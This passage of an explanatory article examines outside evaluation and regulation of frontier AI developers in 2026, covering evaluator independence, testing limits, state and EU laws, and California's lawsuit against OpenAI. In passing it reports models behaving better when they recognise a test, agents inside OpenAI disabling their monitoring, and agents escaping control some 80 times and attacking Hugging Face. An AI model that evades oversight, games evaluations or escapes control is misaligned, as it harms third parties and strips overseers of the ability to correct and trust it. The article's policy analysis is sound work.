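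METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could probably survive losing the goodwill of any one developer. However, it accepts free use of AI models and still depends on developers for access. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing power "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

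METR has a fairly reassuring public record. It wrote that Anthropic had not adequately supported one of its "very low" risk ratings, and it helped expose weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please its hosts would have been less likely to publish either finding. These examples are weaker evidence against the subtler worry that METR shares Anthropic's assumptions, or would be gentler with Anthropic than with a competitor. Outsiders could check for favouritism if METR put the same questions to both companies and published the answers side by side, but it can't do this at present because OpenAI has given it a much narrower task.

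Job prospects create another conflict of interest. Vinh Nguyen, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that AI companies have lured staff from outside reviewers with shares and better pay. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to annoy it, even if their current employer takes no money from it. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people moving in either direction between developers and reviewers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among the company's protocols.

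An evaluator that is independent of developers can still be a security risk. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but an organisation with access to several developers' secrets is an obvious target, so developers have some reason to be careful about what they share.

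### What a test can predict

Several evaluators acknowledge the limits of their methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to use test results to learn much about a model outside the test's particular settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that researchers don't yet know how to evaluate even the simplest AI well, and that results become less reliable as tests move from a single model to groups of agents.

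A model may behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that developers are losing the ability to test how models behave when the models believe nobody is watching. If he is right, running more of the same tests won't help much, because a model that behaves well only under observation will pass them just as a well-behaved one would.

Mallen thinks the tests have some value. He believes there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks to pursue goals that extend far beyond the task. Conrad Stosz of Transluce considers test results among the industry's best evidence on safety, but says it is hard to know at any moment whether they are sufficient.

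Developers make outside verification harder by giving evaluators little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test Astra before its release, and SecureBio says it got four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that evaluators accept such terms because the companies have "all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

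Embedded evaluators may help most by relying less on tests. They can examine what models did during training and everyday internal work, when the models had less reason to suspect they were being tested. One claim Apollo will assess is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use. Apollo needs complete records to check this, but OpenAI disclosed in October that some agents working inside the company had been able to disable their monitoring.

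### A standards body and a White House accord

Embedded evaluators who find a fault still can't make a developer correct it. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that supervises US stockbrokers. By mid-September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before release, according to CNN reporting relayed by Rubio-Licht. No such body appears to have begun work by December.

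The stockbrokers' body can write rules and fine or expel members because Congress and a federal agency back its authority. A body that AI developers set up by themselves could test models, but it would probably struggle to stop a member from releasing one. Elon Musk suggested a simpler scheme in which leading American and Chinese developers test one another's models. Rivals have the expertise to find faults and a strong incentive to look for them, but they also have an incentive to exaggerate them, so someone neutral would have to judge the results.

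On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. NPR describes these steps as voluntary and the meeting as a signal that no federal regulation would follow for now.

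OpenAI cites the accord as a reason for its November assessments, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Thezvi thinks OpenAI may well have met its commitment under the accord, and noticed that the company's announcement didn't mention Altman's pledge of 12 September. If OpenAI did meet that commitment, it can describe its retreat from Altman's stronger individual pledge as compliance with a weaker joint one.

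A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would go further by requiring developers to admit embedded evaluators. OpenAI deserves credit for supporting the bill, but its support is less convincing because it has not yet given evaluators the access it promised.

### What the laws require

Some developers already have legal duties, though most of these concern documents that the developers write themselves.

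| Law | Main duty | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents | The attorney general can sue, but the act requires no independent audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours | A new state office, with the attorney general able to sue | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
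| EU rules for general-purpose models | Assess and reduce the serious risks of the most capable models; report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents and evaluate models itself | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois legislators have gone further on verification by passing SB 315, which provides for annual audits from 2028 and was awaiting the governor's signature by May, according to CIO Dive. A developer covered by the bill would no longer be the only one to assess its own compliance. But the audits are two years away, which is a long time in this industry, and there may not be enough qualified auditors by then.

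The EU's rules have the strictest penalties of these and give the regulator the most power to investigate directly. But companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they write their own safety frameworks. NPR reports that the rules also encourage developers to use outside evaluators but don't firmly require it.

The American fines are small. Gallagher compares California's $1 million maximum with Anthropic's revenue, which was approaching $20 billion a year when she wrote. At that rate the company took in $1 million every 26 minutes, while an EU fine of 3% would come to $600 million. A developer that weighed only the money would ignore California's law whenever complying meant a delay likely to cost more than the fine. In practice, a court's finding that a developer had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt the developer much more than the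 fine, because customers and investors would take such a finding more seriously than a watchdog's accusation.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

California's SB 53 makes a developer's own framework legally binding, so developers have a reason to promise less in it. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework that is less detailed than its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it kept as a separate, voluntary document. Gallagher calls this a "dual-track system" and finds it disappointing from a company that had endorsed the law.

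When Anthropic introduced the compliance framework in December 2025, it said the framework would cover its legal duties, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what Anthropic considered best practice, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it. This is a sensible reason to have two documents. If a company could be fined whenever it missed an ambitious goal, its lawyers would soon remove such goals, and Anthropic's Roadmap depends on setting goals the company might miss.

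It is unclear why Anthropic's binding compliance framework had to be so thin. The company could have included the safeguards it already ran and left only its more speculative plans in the voluntary policy. For instance, a binding commitment to keep the biological-weapons filters running on every platform would have added little burden unless the filters failed.

OpenAI similarly uses a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's law. The company describes it as meeting the "baseline legal requirements" of several laws. The disputed rule on misalignment safeguards is in the Preparedness Framework. A critic who catches OpenAI breaking the Preparedness Framework may therefore have to show that the *Frontier Governance Framework* required the same thing.

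SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including in the voluntary documents, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If Anthropic knowingly misdescribed a safeguard in a Risk Report, it could break the law without breaching its compliance framework.

### California's case against OpenAI

California tried another means of enforcement on 16 November, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he accused the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both rules long predate frontier AI and apply to all kinds of businesses.

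California alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. In his office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Attorney General Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing models without adequate safeguards. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the risky practices, which could cost it far more than $1 million.

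OpenAI says the state has singled it out over a problem that every major developer has found. The company cites the technical report it published, the independent report it commissioned and the organisations it notified. No court has tested the allegations, and a company can make a serious mistake without having lied about its safeguards.

The case also shows how hard it is for a government to find out what happens inside a developer. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the state says in its complaint that it received little beyond public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation of stonewalling. If the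 complaint is accurate, METR's six employees at Anthropic may know more about that company than California's attorney general can find out about OpenAI.

The state also relies on OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents at least 80 times. This use of the admission could discourage other developers from looking for such incidents. Courts and legislators can reduce this problem by counting prompt disclosure toward a lighter penalty and concealment toward a heavier one.

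### The auditors' own record

Someone who relies on an audit trusts the auditor instead of the developer on one matter. This is usually an improvement, because the auditor doesn't profit from the release and has a narrower job. How much of an improvement depends on how many false claims the auditor catches.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 safety claims are false. An auditor who catches half of the false claims and never rejects a true one will approve 90 claims, 10 of them false, so an approved claim still has about an 11% chance of being false. If the auditor catches nine in ten of the false claims, only two of the 82 approved claims are false, or about 2%. Readers who don't know the auditor's catch rate can't tell which of these error rates applies.

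Auditors could measure how reliably they detect faults by looking for ones planted as a test. For example, a developer might, under supervision, switch off a filter on a sealed copy of a platform to see whether the audit team notices. Auditors should also publish how often developers refused them access and every case in which a claim they approved later proved false.

Brundage and colleagues propose supervising this work through a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Without such a body, the developers who choose their own evaluators will also be the main judges of which evaluators are good.

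Regulators also need a track record, so a state office that receives incident reports should publish how many it investigated, how long it took and what it made developers change. California has one major lawsuit against a frontier developer over the conduct of its agents, filed four months after the attack, and New York's office has not yet enforced its act. Evaluators moved into developers' offices only this autumn, so it is too early to know what they miss.
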